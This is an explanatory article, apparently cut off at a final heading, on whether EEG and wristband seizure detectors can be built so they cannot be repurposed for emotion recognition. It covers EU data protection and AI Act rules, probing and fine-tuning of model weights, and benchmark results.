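# Purpose limitation by design in medical AI: can a seizure detector be built so that it cannot recognise emotions?

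## Seizure detectors, purpose limitation and what "cannot" means

A seizure detector monitors signals from the brain or body of a person with epilepsy and raises an alarm when those signals look like a seizure. Many detectors now rely on machine learning. Engineers train a network on recordings in which neurologists have marked where each seizure begins and ends. The same signals carry some information about emotion, so the equipment could also be used for emotion recognition. Here, emotion recognition means inferring a person's emotional state from bodily signals, whether or not the inference is accurate.

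European data protection law already restricts that second use. Under the rule of purpose limitation, an organisation that collects personal data for one stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. A hospital that records brain signals to detect seizures therefore may not use them to report on a patient's mood to their employer. But the rule does not change what the equipment can do. The question is whether engineers can build a seizure detector that cannot recognise emotions, so that the wearer does not have to trust everyone who ever handles it.

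The concern here is function creep, which Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, describes as the expansion of an algorithmic system's functions away from its initial purpose. A seizure detector is a good candidate for this because people wear one for months or years, at work and in bed, and can't easily take it off in protest without risking a seizure that nobody notices.

### From sensor to alarm

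In electroencephalography (EEG), electrodes on the scalp pick up voltages of tens of microvolts, which large groups of nerve cells produce when they are active together. The device samples each channel a few hundred times a second and divides the signal into windows, typically a few seconds long. With 19 channels, 256 samples a second and four-second windows, each window contains 19,456 numbers.

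A neural network with two parts then processes the window. The encoder, which is nearly all of the network, turns the 19,456 numbers into a much shorter list, say 128 numbers, called the representation of the window. The head, a small final part, turns the representation into a score between 0 and 1. If the score stays above a threshold for several windows in a row, the device sounds an alarm or messages a carer's phone. Older detectors have the same two parts, but an engineer wrote the encoder by hand as a set of formulas for quantities such as the power of the signal in a few frequency bands.

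Detectors wait for several flagged windows before sounding an alarm because even rare errors add up. A day holds 21,600 four-second windows, so a detector that wrongly flagged one window in a thousand, and sounded each time, would give more than twenty false alarms a day. A higher threshold or a longer run of flagged windows reduces that number, but some alarms then come late or not at all.

Detectors differ mainly in what they record. Scalp EEG with a full set of electrodes is used mostly in hospitals, though some home devices use a few electrodes behind the ear or under a headband. Implanted systems record from electrodes on or inside the brain, which gives a cleaner signal from fewer places. Some of them, such as the American company NeuroPace's RNS System, respond with a small electrical pulse instead of an alarm. Wristbands measure movement and skin conductance instead of brain activity.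 They are designed to detect convulsive seizures, in which rhythmic jerking and a surge in skin conductance tend to occur together. Skin conductance rises when the sweat glands become active and is also a standard laboratory measure of emotional arousal, so wristbands raise the problem of emotion recognition too.

### Probes, fine-tuning and the from-scratch baseline

Training adjusts the network's weights, the stored numbers that determine what it computes, to better distinguish seizures from everything else. It does not push the network to discard information irrelevant to seizures, so the representation may hold a good deal that the alarm never uses.

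Researchers test for leftover emotional information with a probe, which is a small classifier. They freeze the encoder, run recordings with known emotion labels through it, and train the probe to predict the labels from the resulting representations. Accuracy above chance is evidence of leakage, meaning that an observer of the representations can learn something about emotion from them.

Someone who has a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model as well as probe it. They can replace the seizure head with a new one and continue training the encoder itself on emotion data. Fine-tuning is routine in the field. An EEG foundation model is a network that its developers pre-train on many EEG recordings so that others can adapt it to many tasks. Adapting a model to a task it was not built for counts as repurposing.

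A fine-tuned seizure detector that recognises emotions with 70% accuracy sounds alarming, but the figure means little alone. The person who did the fine-tuning needed emotion recordings and computing time, and with those they could have trained a fresh network and ignored the detector. The accuracy they would have reached that way, with the same data and the same effort, is the from-scratch baseline. What the detector contributed is the difference:

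head start = accuracy after fine-tuning − accuracy from scratch

If the fresh network also reaches 70%, the detector did not help. If it reaches 60%, the head start is ten points. The size of the head start usually depends on how much emotion data the person has, because pre-training tends to help most when labelled examples are scarce. Any figure for the head start should therefore be reported with the amount of data used.

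### What the law forbids

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets out purpose limitation. The "controller", whoever decides why and how to process personal data, must collect it for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and must not process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. In practice, much of this is paperwork. Under the checklist in PANELFIT's *Purpose limitation*, guidance from a European research project, controllers identify their purposes, document them, tell people about them, and check any new purpose for compatibility or get specific consent. A controller can complete the whole checklist without changing what the data could reveal.

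Article 25 requires data protection "by design and by default". Controllers must adopt technical and organisational measures that put the data protection principles, including purpose limitation, into effect, and by default must process only the data that each purpose needs. Article 25 does not require them to make misuse impossible. What they must do depends on the state of the art and on cost, and an organisational measure such as an access policy can be enough. The duty also falls on the controller, who may be a hospital with no say in how the manufacturer built the device.

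The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the current Act, gives the definition of an emotion recognition system in Article 3(39): an AI system "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people from their biometric data. The definition depends on the system's purpose and contains no test of capability. The nearest guide to whose purpose counts is Article 3(12), which defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Two wristbands with identical sensors and model weights could therefore be classified differently because their manuals differ.

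Brain signals and skin conductance probably count as biometric data, since the Act's definition covers personal data about physiological characteristics and does not require that the data identify anyone. But *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out that a recital of the Act ties the term to the GDPR's narrower definition, which requires unique identification, while the European Commission's guidelines follow the broader one.

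Article 5(1)(f) goes further and bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers use as well as sale, so an employer who used a seizure detector to infer staff emotions would break it regardless of the instructions in the manual. According to FPF, the Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to include hiring, and the medical exception narrowly. Under that interpretation, therapeutic uses need a certified medical device, monitoring for stress or burnout does not qualify, and nobody may use data gathered under the exception for any other purpose. Pain and fatigue are not emotions under the Act. Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but high-risk, which imposes several duties on the provider.

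A seizure detector that only detects seizures is plainly outside the ban. FPF finds it unclear whether the ban covers products that infer emotions as a side function, such as a meeting transcriber that also reports moods. A detector whose representation happens to contain information about emotion that nobody reads out is further from the ban's scope than these products.

European lawmakers have written a capability test for another use of AI. The July 2026 amendments added a ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images. Under the new Article 5(1a) in Osborne Clarke's text, a provider can break the ban without intending that use if the system's design, training, architecture or capabilities make such images reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, and adequate safeguards are missing. No such clause exists for emotion recognition, and a similar one might not cover a seizure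 detector that needs fine-tuning to recognise emotions. The image rule covers only what a system can do "without requiring significant technical modification", and fine-tuning an encoder on a new task would quite possibly count as significant.

The Act does impose a general duty of risk management for high-risk systems. Most seizure detectors will fall into this category because they are medical devices that need outside certification. Article 9 requires providers to assess the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and to remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. This is the best legal basis for requiring the limit to be built in. It depends on arguing that emotion recognition by a third party is a foreseeable misuse of a seizure detector, which a manufacturer could dispute.

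The duty is also some way off. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, postponed the high-risk rules, and it has been in force since 27 July 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) records. The dates that matter for a seizure detector are now these:

- The ban on inferring emotions at work and in education has applied since 2 February 2025, and the amendments did not move it.
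- The duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emotion recognition, apply from 2 December 2027.
- The duties for AI in products that already need certification under other EU law, medical devices among them, apply from 2 August 2028.

Detectors already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply to them are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The ban on workplace emotion inference has no exemption for systems already on the market. For medical devices, the Commission may reduce individual duties, including risk management, where device law already protects people equally well.

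### Purpose limitation for trained models

All these rules apply to personal data or to a system in use, and a file of model weights on a server is often neither. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, a January 2024 preprint by the philosopher Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Ruschemeier, bases its argument on this gap. In its hypothetical example, a university hospital trains a model to predict psychiatric diagnoses such as depression from voice recordings of volunteer patients. The researchers anonymise the recordings and train the model in a way that leaves no personal data in the weights. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so the hospital may sell the model to an insurance company, which can run it on recordings from its telephone hotline.

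The GDPR applies again when the insurer uses the model on a particular applicant, but an applicant who refuses consent doesn't get insured. The insurer may also embed the model in a larger risk calculation, so that the predicted diagnosis need never appear as an output. The risk falls on anyone whose voice the insurer can record, rather than on the volunteers, so the original patients' consent does little to address it. The same model could also go to a firm that assesses job interviews. *AI models*, heise online's interview with both researchers, reports that one company already offers employers software to recognise depressed applicants by voice.

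Their remedy is to extend purpose limitation from data to models. Nobody could train, use or pass on a model for purposes other than those for which its training data was collected, and anyone training on an existing dataset would have to show its original purpose. Developers would assess a model's possible uses in advance, including unintended ones, and register the model with an authority if any of those uses were high-risk. The Act lists emotion recognition as high-risk, so developers would presumably have to register a seizure encoder that lends itself to that use. The authority could also insist on hosted access, where outsiders send inputs to the model and receive its outputs but never its weights.

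The main objection is that purpose limitation does not fit how research works. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier report that most writers on big data and purpose limitation find the two incompatible, because large datasets are valuable for the unplanned findings they produce. They answer that limiting the model makes people more willing to share data, since patients have more reason to volunteer if they trust that the model will be used only in medicine. This argument has some merit, and Biega and Finck, in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, support it indirectly by showing that data-driven systems could work with much less data than they currently collect.

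It does not fully meet the objection, though. Suppose a seizure encoder turns out to be good at spotting strokes. If its purpose were defined narrowly, as "detecting seizures", the hospital could not use it for that. A broad purpose such as "medical care", which is Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's own example, would allow it, but would also allow a psychiatric clinic to use the encoder to recognise emotions. A purpose broad enough to permit the welcome unexpected uses also permits some unwelcome ones, and someone has to decide case by case.

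Enforcement is the other difficulty. In the heise online interview Ruschemeier argues that models are easier to regulate than datasets because building them takes infrastructure that can't spring up everywhere. That is a fair description of large language models. It fits seizure detectors badly, since a network small enough to run on a wristband is small enough to email. Contractual limits have a poor record as well. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* observes that terms against training rival models on OpenAI's outputs did not stop *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024)

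Data is hard to hold to its purpose. *Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) notes that anyone can feed released data into any model, and proposes altering the data so that only one authorised model can interpret it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier concede in the abstract of the version they published in 2025 that purpose limitation is often impossible to enforce against powerful models, and they propose better law. The alternative is to change what the detector can do, in which case the meaning of "cannot" matters a great deal.

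### Four claims and four actors

A manufacturer that says its detector cannot recognise emotions might mean any of four things. These meanings differ in who could prove the claim false and what that person has available to do so.

| Claim | Actor | What the actor has |
|---|---|---|
| The product does not report emotion | A recipient of alarms: a relative, a nurse, an employer | Alarms and their times |
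| Nobody can read emotion from its outputs or internal features | A cloud service that runs part of the network | Scores and representations for every window |
| Its weights give no head start on emotion recognition | A holder of the weights | The encoder and head, with freedom to retrain them |
| Nobody can turn the whole device to emotion recognition | The manufacturer | The sensor, the raw signal and control of the software |

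Practically no seizure detector reports emotion, and a buyer can check this by reading the manual and looking at the app. The AI Act's definition operates at roughly the same level. A product that does not report emotion protects the wearer from a recipient who takes each alarm at face value. If a recipient collects months of alarms and looks for patterns in them, the wearer's protection depends on the stronger claim about outputs.

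The claim about features matters when some of the computation happens off the wristband. Suppose the wristband runs the encoder and sends the 128 numbers to a company's server, which runs the head. The company never receives the raw signal, but it can train a probe on those numbers. The claim is therefore meaningful only if it specifies which layer of the network the company sees and how strong a probe it can train. It must also specify whether the probe has to do no better than guessing, or only no better than someone who knows when the seizures happened.

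A network's representation can be free of information about emotion without its weights being harmless, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a network's early layers may have learned to separate brain activity from blinks and muscle noise, while its last layer discards everything except the evidence for a seizure. The last layer's output gives the cloud service no information about emotion, but anyone who holds the weights can remove that layer and use the early ones to train an emotion recogniser more easily than from scratch. An untrained encoder with random weights may preserve enough of the signal for a probe to find emotion in its representation, but its weights give no such advantage, because training from scratch also starts with random weights.

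An actor can move from one row of the table to another. A thief who copies the memory of a lost wristband becomes a holder of the weights, and so does a researcher who downloads a public release. With hosted access, an outsider who would otherwise hold the weights sees only what the host sends back, so the claim about outputs is the one that matters for that outsider.

The manufacturer is the hardest actor to constrain because it has the raw signal and can send out a software update that replaces the seizure network with an emotion network it trained elsewhere. It then makes no difference whether the old weights would have made emotion recognition easier to learn, or what information the old network's representation left out. The limit must come from a sensor that never records the signals needed to recognise emotions, or from hardware that will not run the new network.

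## How much emotion the recorded signals carry

A sensor could leave out emotion only if emotion and seizures appeared in different parts of the signal, but they mostly involve the same electrodes, frequency bands and sweat glands. The main difference is that seizures change the signal much more than emotions do.

### Seizures and emotions in EEG

During a seizure, large groups of nerve cells fire in step, and a rhythm appears in the EEG that stands out from the background. Neurologists look at how this rhythm evolves over seconds or minutes as it changes frequency, usually grows, and often spreads to neighbouring electrodes. Some seizures have a distinctive pattern. In a typical absence seizure, a brief lapse of awareness most common in children, a sharp spike and a slow wave repeat about three times a second across the whole head. Many people with epilepsy also have isolated spikes between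 seizures, some lasting only tens of milliseconds.

No neurologist could look at an EEG trace and point to sadness. Researchers infer emotion from statistics instead, chiefly the power of the signal in each frequency band at each electrode. The usual bands run from delta (1–4 Hz) through theta, alpha and beta to gamma (above 30 Hz). A common feature is differential entropy, which for a roughly Gaussian signal with variance σ² in a given band is

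h = ½ log(2πeσ²)

A signal's variance within a frequency band is its power in that band, so differential entropy is half the logarithm of band power plus a constant. Hand-built seizure detectors also rely on band power, so an engineer who removed it to hide emotion would remove a standard seizure feature.

Some of the emotional information in EEG recordings comes from muscles rather than the brain. Face and scalp muscles produce strong high-frequency activity, especially near the forehead and temples, so a model that relies on gamma power may be detecting a smile or a clenched jaw. This makes little difference to the wearer's privacy, because a smile can also reveal an emotion.

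### Skin conductance and heart rate

The sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for exertion or danger, controls the sweat glands. A startling noise or an embarrassing question raises skin conductance within a few seconds, and it then gradually falls. The rise does not show whether the person felt fear or delight. A convulsive seizure activates the same nerves much more strongly, so conductance climbs steeply and can stay high for minutes after the shaking stops.

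Many seizures also speed up the heart sharply, while an emotion may change heart rate by only a few beats a minute and alter the small variations in the time between beats. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga (2023), in *EU law and emotion data*, list heart rate and skin conductance among the measurements that existing systems use to infer emotion. Climbing stairs raises both, which makes it harder to infer emotion from them and is one reason wristbands also measure movement.

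### The two test sets

The strongest evidence that one kind of signal supports both emotion recognition and seizure detection comes from EEG foundation models, which researchers have tested on both tasks.

The usual test of emotion recognition is FACED, a set of recordings from 123 people who each watched 28 film clips. Each clip was meant to evoke one of nine states: anger, disgust, fear, sadness, amusement, inspiration, joy, tenderness or a neutral mood. Researchers score models by balanced accuracy, which is the share of recording windows labelled correctly for each state, averaged over the nine states. Guessing gives one in nine, or 11.1%.

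CHB-MIT, a common dataset for seizure detection, holds 980 hours of scalp EEG from 23 young patients. *NeurDuo-EEG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides it into 117,553 windows of 30 seconds, of which only 0.456% contain seizure activity. A model that never reported a seizure would be right more than 99% of the time, so accuracy is useless here, and the paper uses the area under the precision-recall curve instead. Precision is the share of flagged windows that contain a seizure, and recall is the share of seizure windows that are flagged. Lowering the threshold for flagging a window raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1 and a random one about 0.0046.

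The more familiar area under the ROC curve, the chance that a window with a seizure scores higher than one without, can mislead on this data. Wang and colleagues scored a hypothetical model that is given no EEG, only whether each hour-long recording contains a seizure. It reached 0.905 on the ROC measure but 0.024 on the precision-recall measure. A good score can come from a shortcut that has little to do with the task, and the emotion results have a similar problem.

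### One general encoder for both tasks

NeurDuo-EEG, which appeared in September 2026, comes in three sizes. Its developers pre-trained it on 3,955 hours of unlabelled EEG by having it predict a coded version of the next half-second of signal at each electrode. About 1% of those hours came from emotion experiments and almost a quarter from a hospital collection of seizure recordings. The pre-training data included neither FACED nor CHB-MIT.

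After fine-tuning, the largest version scored 60.7% on emotion (FACED) and 0.471 on seizures (CHB-MIT). The middle-sized version scored slightly higher on emotion (61.0%) but lower on seizures (0.392). The largest version's seizure score is about a hundred times chance, and the best of the nine rival methods scored 0.285. But at a threshold that catches at least half of the seizure windows, the largest version raises about one false alarm an hour, so it is still far from a detector that people could use in daily life.

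Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the network for each task. The two scores therefore show that EEG carries both kinds of information and that a general encoder can adapt to either. They do not show that a network trained only on seizures has learned anything about emotion. Researchers would have to probe such a network to test that.

Dou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis*, come closer to a shared encoder. They pre-trained a model called INCEPT on about 11,000 hours of unlabelled routine hospital EEG, with no emotion experiments, then froze it and trained a linear probe for each task. The probe for FACED reached 76.5%. The probe for Siena, which has recordings from 14 people with epilepsy, scored 0.904 on the ROC measure, though the test covered only two patients. Both probes used the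 same representation, so pre-training on hospital recordings was enough to make emotion labels easy to recover from an encoder that is also useful for seizures. INCEPT is also a general encoder, which its developers designed to keep information for many tasks.

### How much of this comes from pre-training

The smallest NeurDuo, with 4.7 million weights in its encoder, scored 58.9% on FACED after pre-training. When the researchers started the same network from random weights and trained it on the same emotion data, it scored 48.8%. General pre-training therefore gave a head start of 10.1 points, but a seizure detector's weights could give more or less.

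The more important result for purpose limitation is that a model trained from random weights achieved nearly four fifths of the pre-trained model's improvement over guessing. Making a detector's weights useless for emotion recognition would therefore remove at most the rest of that improvement.

That advantage can also be smaller than ten points. In tests by Dou and colleagues, the EEGConformer network, trained from scratch on FACED, reached 80.7%, which was better than the frozen INCEPT and about four points below the fine-tuned one. An attacker can choose the architecture that works best, so a fair from-scratch baseline has to use that architecture too.

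Results from broader benchmarks differ on how much pre-training adds. *EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 foundation models on 13 datasets, with tasks including clinical detection and emotion recognition, and found that specialist networks trained from scratch remain competitive on many tasks. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) ran more than 20,000 evaluations and found that foundation models were ahead on most tasks and that pre-training beat training the same architecture from scratch.

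The benchmarks also conflict on scarce data. In *EEG-FM-Audit*, Wang, Yang and Coyle (2026) concluded that pre-training is indispensable when labelled examples are few, but Chen and colleagues found larger and more consistent gains as labelled data increased. More emotion data could therefore shrink or enlarge the head start.

### Where the two tasks diverge

The NeurDuo experiments also included three conventional methods with no pre-training. They suggest that the overlap between seizure and emotion information is only partial.

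| Method | What it measures | Emotion (FACED) | Seizures (CHB-MIT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band power | Mainly power and signal statistics at each electrode | 17.3% | 0.209 |
| Covariance | How electrodes vary together in each band | 18.5% | 0.285 |
| Waveform | The shape of the signal over time | 22.9% | 0.006 |
| Chance | | 11.1% | 0.005 |

The covariance method detected seizures better than any of the six foundation models it was compared with, but it scored barely above chance at recognising emotion. If that result held up, a detector built on such features would reveal little about emotion while detecting seizures fairly well. However, a low score from one classifier is weak evidence that the information is absent. A stronger classifier, or one trained on a single wearer, might recognise emotion better.

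Another result suggests that emotion recognition, at least on FACED, depends more than seizure detection on fine differences between places on the scalp. When the researchers rebuilt the small NeurDuo without separate representations for each electrode and pre-trained it again, its emotion score fell from 58.9% to 46.0%, while its seizure score barely changed, from 0.413 to 0.412. The drop in emotion accuracy is far larger than the variation between runs, but seizure scores vary widely between groups of patients, so the seizure comparison is imprecise.

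### Feelings or film clips

All of the FACED scores above come from people whose data was not used in training, so memorising individuals cannot explain them. In the NeurDuo and INCEPT tests, the training data came from 80 people, the data for choosing the best version of the model from another 20, and the test data from another 23.

However, the clips were the same 28 throughout. Each clip belongs to exactly one emotion, so a model that could tell which clip was playing would score 100% without measuring any feeling. A model could plausibly do this, because people watching the same film have partly similar brain responses to its cuts, sounds and faces, and they tend to look at the same things and blink at the same moments.

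The waveform method's score of 22.9% suggests that this happens. A linear classifier on the raw waveform can use only what rises and falls at the same moment in different people, because rhythms with different timing cancel out. A slammed door in the film could plausibly produce the same timing across 123 people, but there is no obvious reason why an emotion such as tenderness would. Double the chance score is hard to explain any other way, although the more powerful models may well use other information too.

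Window length also has a large effect. Wang and colleagues used ten-second windows, while Dou and colleagues used thirty-second ones. Both tested CBraMod, an older EEG foundation model, and split the people into the same group sizes of 80, 20 and 23.

| Model | Training on FACED | Window | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurDuo, small | From random weights | 10 s | 48.8% |
| CBraMod | Fine-tuned | 10 s | 53.7% |
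| NeurDuo, middle-sized | Fine-tuned | 10 s | 61.0% |
| INCEPT | Frozen encoder, linear probe | 30 s | 76.5% |
| EEGConformer | From random weights | 30 s | 80.7% |
| CBraMod | Fine-tuned | 30 s | 84.2% |
| INCEPT | Fine-tuned | 30 s | 84.8% |

CBraMod gained 30 points between the two set-ups. A longer window gives more evidence of a slowly changing mood, but it also contains more of the clip, and other training details also differed. At the low end, *Temporal Feature Extractors in EEG Foundation Models* (Yüce, Leffler and colleagues, 2026) reports 36–40% with a frozen encoder and 43–45% after fine-tuning, using ten-second windows and a lower sampling rate. An accuracy figure for recognising nine emotions therefore means little without the details of the test.

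Dou and colleagues also used SEED-V, in which 16 students watched clips meant to evoke five emotions. They divided the data by clip, so the model had trained on data from the same people but not on that session's test clips. The frozen INCEPT scored 46.9%, against 20% for guessing and 35.8% for the best network trained from scratch. The model therefore seems to use some signal that isn't specific to a particular clip, but that signal may not be emotion, because sad clips may also resemble each other in being slow and quiet.

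SEED-V is also a harder test after correcting for chance. INCEPT's Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.73 on FACED and 0.33 on SEED-V. The four-second windows probably explain part of the difference. A better test would use both new people and new clips, for instance by training on two clips per emotion and testing new people on a third.

### From the laboratory to daily life

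Recognising a clip is of little use to an employer, who has no recordings of other people experiencing the same events as the employee. If much of the accuracy on FACED comes from recognising clips, that part will disappear outside the laboratory.

Recognising emotions outside the laboratory is also harder for other reasons. Volunteers in these experiments sit still, wear a full set of electrodes and watch material chosen to provoke emotion. Someone at work talks, chews and walks about, which disturbs the signal. Their feelings are mostly mild and mixed, and nobody labels them. The FACED volunteers had an average age of about 23, while people with epilepsy are of all ages and often take drugs that alter EEG rhythms. A model trained on the volunteers may therefore work poorly on patients.

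The number of electrodes also matters. The NeurDuo and INCEPT results on FACED used at least 30 channels, while a home device may have two or four. NeurDuo still detects seizures fairly well with two electrodes, but only its emotion score fell when the network lost information about which electrode each signal came from. The laboratory figures of 60% or 80% probably overstate how well someone could recognise emotions from a wearable seizure detector today.

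Psychologists also disagree about whether emotions have fixed bodily signatures. Paul Ekman's theory of basic emotions holds that a small set of emotions, such as anger and fear, are universal and show in characteristic expressions. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga note that most emotion-recognition systems adopt these categories, which researchers have disputed from early on. Critics such as Lisa Feldman Barrett argue that the bodily state accompanying an emotion can vary widely with the person and the situation, and that different emotions can share the same bodily state.

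If the critics are right, a universal emotion reader won't work well on anyone, but a model built for one wearer of a seizure detector still might. Such a model needs only regularities within that person, whom the detector may record for years. Someone who could match the recordings to diary entries, messages or a work calendar might learn what stress looks like in that wearer, even if it looks different in everyone else.

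### Why wrong inferences still do harm

An inaccurate emotion detector can harm the wearer more than an accurate one. Suppose a system flags fear in 90% of the recording windows where it occurs and in 10% of those where it doesn't. If the wearer is afraid in one window in a hundred, eleven of every twelve flags are false. An employer who receives the flags would think the employee is anxious, and the employee can't easily prove otherwise because there is no independent record of what they felt.

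Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga describe several ways in which emotion data can hurt people. A seller could charge more to a customer who seems anxious about the price of a flight, and an employer could reject someone whose data suggests a mood disorder. People from groups that have reason to find security checks stressful could look suspicious at a border. Overcharging mostly requires the inference to be right often enough to be profitable, while the other two can do harm when the inference is wrong. People who feel watched and classified can also express themselves less freely, however accurate the inferences are.

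They also point out that the GDPR gives extra protection to heart rate and skin conductance as health data, but does not list the emotions a system infers from them as specially protected data. So the argument for a technical limit holds even if emotion recognition works poorly, as long as someone could plausibly sell it and someone else would act on the result.

### When emotion is part of the seizure

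Emotion can be a symptom of a seizure. Focal seizures, which start in a limited area of the brain, can begin with sudden fear, often when they involve the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. Doctors sometimes mistake these seizures for panic attacks, and vice versa. Gelastic seizures produce laughter, usually without amusement. Their best-known cause is a hypothalamic hamartoma, a benign malformation near the base of the brain. More rarely, seizures produce crying.

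Seizures that cause fear make "cannot recognise emotions" harder to define. A detector for someone who has them must respond to the electrical discharge that causes the fear, and anyone who knows the diagnosis can guess from an alarm that the person is afraid. If engineers trained the network to discard every pattern that accompanies fear, it might miss these seizures. A more workable rule would limit what the system reveals about emotion beyond the fact that a seizure is under way.

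Even this limit has a medical drawback. A record of fear or irritability around the time of seizures could help a neurologist distinguish seizures from panic attacks, or notice that a drug is affecting a patient's mood. A detector that reveals nothing about emotion outside seizures could not provide this record, so the clinic would have to ask the patient or use a separate device, for which the patient would give separate consent.

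## Narrowing the detector: fewer channels, filtered signals, smaller networks

A seizure detector doesn't need everything in a hospital recording. Its engineers decide how many electrodes it has, which frequencies it keeps, what it sends to other machines and how large its network is. Any of these choices could reduce the accuracy of emotion recognition more than that of seizure detection. Choices about the sensor are the safest, because later software can't undo them.

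### Why discarded information stays lost

Let E be the wearer's emotion, X the full signal and Y the reduced version that the device stores. Mutual information, written I(E; X), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about E on average. If Y depends on the emotion only through X, the data processing inequality applies:

I(E; Y) ≤ I(E; X)

Anyone who has the full recording can make the reduced one from it, so whatever they could work out from the reduced recording they could also work out from the full one. The same reasoning applies to anything software later computes from the reduced recording, however good the software is. For example, *EMAG* (2026) presents a method for estimating the signals at missing electrodes from those at the remaining ones. Such a method can fill the gaps with what is typical of other recordings, but it can't recover anything about this wearer's emotion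 that the remaining electrodes failed to pick up.

However, the two sides of the inequality can be equal, and they will be nearly equal if a dropped electrode only duplicated its neighbours. The inequality also describes the best possible guess from each signal, but a real classifier sometimes does better with less input because it has less noise to learn by mistake. Finally, the inequality applies only if the device really discards the rest of the signal. If a wristband samples everything and its software then deletes most of it, an update can stop the deletion, whereas restoring a missing electrode is much harder.

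### Fewer electrodes

Wang and colleagues repeated their seizure test on CHB-MIT with two channels instead of 15. They kept T7, just above the left ear, and P8, towards the back of the head on the right. As before, the scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, and the false alarms are hourly counts at the same kind of threshold.

| NeurDuo version | Score, 15 channels | Score, 2 channels | False alarms, 15 channels | False alarms, 2 channels |
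|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.413 | 0.370 | 0.96 | 1.62 |
| Middle-sized | 0.392 | 0.374 | 1.34 | 1.64 |
| Large | 0.471 | 0.429 | 1.02 | 3.95 |

The small and large versions lost about a tenth of their scores, which is less than the variation between groups of patients (a standard deviation of about 0.17 for the small version). The large version also raised nearly four times as many false alarms, which is more discouraging. Wang and colleagues also changed the size of the network's final layers between the two set-ups, so the electrodes may not explain the whole difference.

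Giving the detector more of the past signal recovers some of the performance lost by using fewer electrodes. On two channels, the small version scored 0.241 with 30 seconds of context and raised about eight false alarms an hour. With 30 minutes, it scored 0.381 and raised about one an hour, close to its false-alarm rate with 15 channels and ten minutes of context.

Emotion recognition can also work with few electrodes, at least when they are chosen for that purpose. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Learning for Cross-Subject, Cross-Population EEG Emotion Decoding*, used SEED, a dataset in which 15 people watched film clips, and trained a network to tell positive clips from negative ones. With all 62 channels, it was right 92.8% of the time on people who were not in its training data. They then ranked the channels by how useful they were to the network, kept the best and retrained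 it. Accuracy stayed close to 92.8% with an average of six channels but dropped with two.

*EMAG* cites a similar result by Valderrama and Sheoran, who found that ten electrodes around the edge of the head matched all 62 on SEED. T7 and P8, the two electrodes that worked fairly well for seizures, are both among those ten, so emotion researchers would also want them.

On DEAP, another emotion dataset, *DEAP DIVE* (2025) reports 84% accuracy with 12 electrodes, 76% with eight and 56–58% with four. The classifier did worse with all available channels (about 80%) than with 12.

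These results suggest that cutting down to two electrodes harms emotion recognition more than seizure detection. The comparison is loose, because none of these studies tested both tasks with the same two electrodes. SEED is also an easy case, because a network can use the same shortcut of recognising the clip. On a two-way version of FACED, the network built by He and colleagues scored only 64.5%. Fine-tuning NeurDuo on FACED with only T7 and P8 would be a more direct test and would take little effort.

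Even a weak emotion signal can become useful when combined across many windows. Suppose a two-electrode classifier picks the right one of two moods in 57% of windows. If its errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 windows would be right about 92% of the time. Errors in neighbouring windows tend to be correlated, so the real gain would be smaller, but a detector records thousands of windows a day and some moods last for hours.

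Using fewer electrodes does not necessarily reduce the emotional information a detector records, because placement matters too. An implant with a few contacts beside the amygdala might pick up more about fear than a full cap of scalp electrodes.

For wristbands, the equivalent step is to leave out the skin conductance sensor and detect convulsions from movement alone. The device would then hold no record of sweating, the most direct measure of arousal it had, although movement can also reveal agitation. It would probably mistake vigorous activity for seizures more often.

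### Narrower bands and slower sampling

Removing frequency bands is less promising. He et al. divided the signal into seven bands, removed one at a time and retrained the network. Accuracy on SEED changed by between −0.9 and +0.2 percentage points. Alpha waves alone (8–12 Hz) gave 88.0%, and alpha with delta gave 91.5%. The worst single band, 16–20 Hz, still gave 59.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

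The single-band figures may be too high. He et al. express each band's power as a share of the total, so the alpha value can still reflect the other bands. A sensor that recorded only alpha might give an emotion recogniser less information. But the results from removing bands also suggest that an engineer would have to delete most of the spectrum to impair emotion recognition much.

Lowering the sampling rate is a crude way to do this. A device that takes f samples a second can represent only frequencies below f/2. Taking 64 samples a second limits it to frequencies below 32 Hz, which removes gamma waves and much of the muscle activity. On SEED, though, the network did slightly better without gamma (93.0%). To remove alpha waves as well, the device would have to take only 16 samples a second. It could still follow the three-per-second rhythm of an absence seizure, but it would flatten the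 sharp spikes and miss seizures that begin with a faster rhythm. The emotion recogniser would still have delta and theta waves to use.

Slow sampling also needs a filter circuit in front of the sampler. Without one, fast rhythms reappear at lower frequencies, an effect called aliasing. At 16 samples a second, a 10 Hz alpha rhythm looks like a 6 Hz rhythm. Much of the information the engineer meant to discard therefore stays in the recording.

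### Sending less than the waveform

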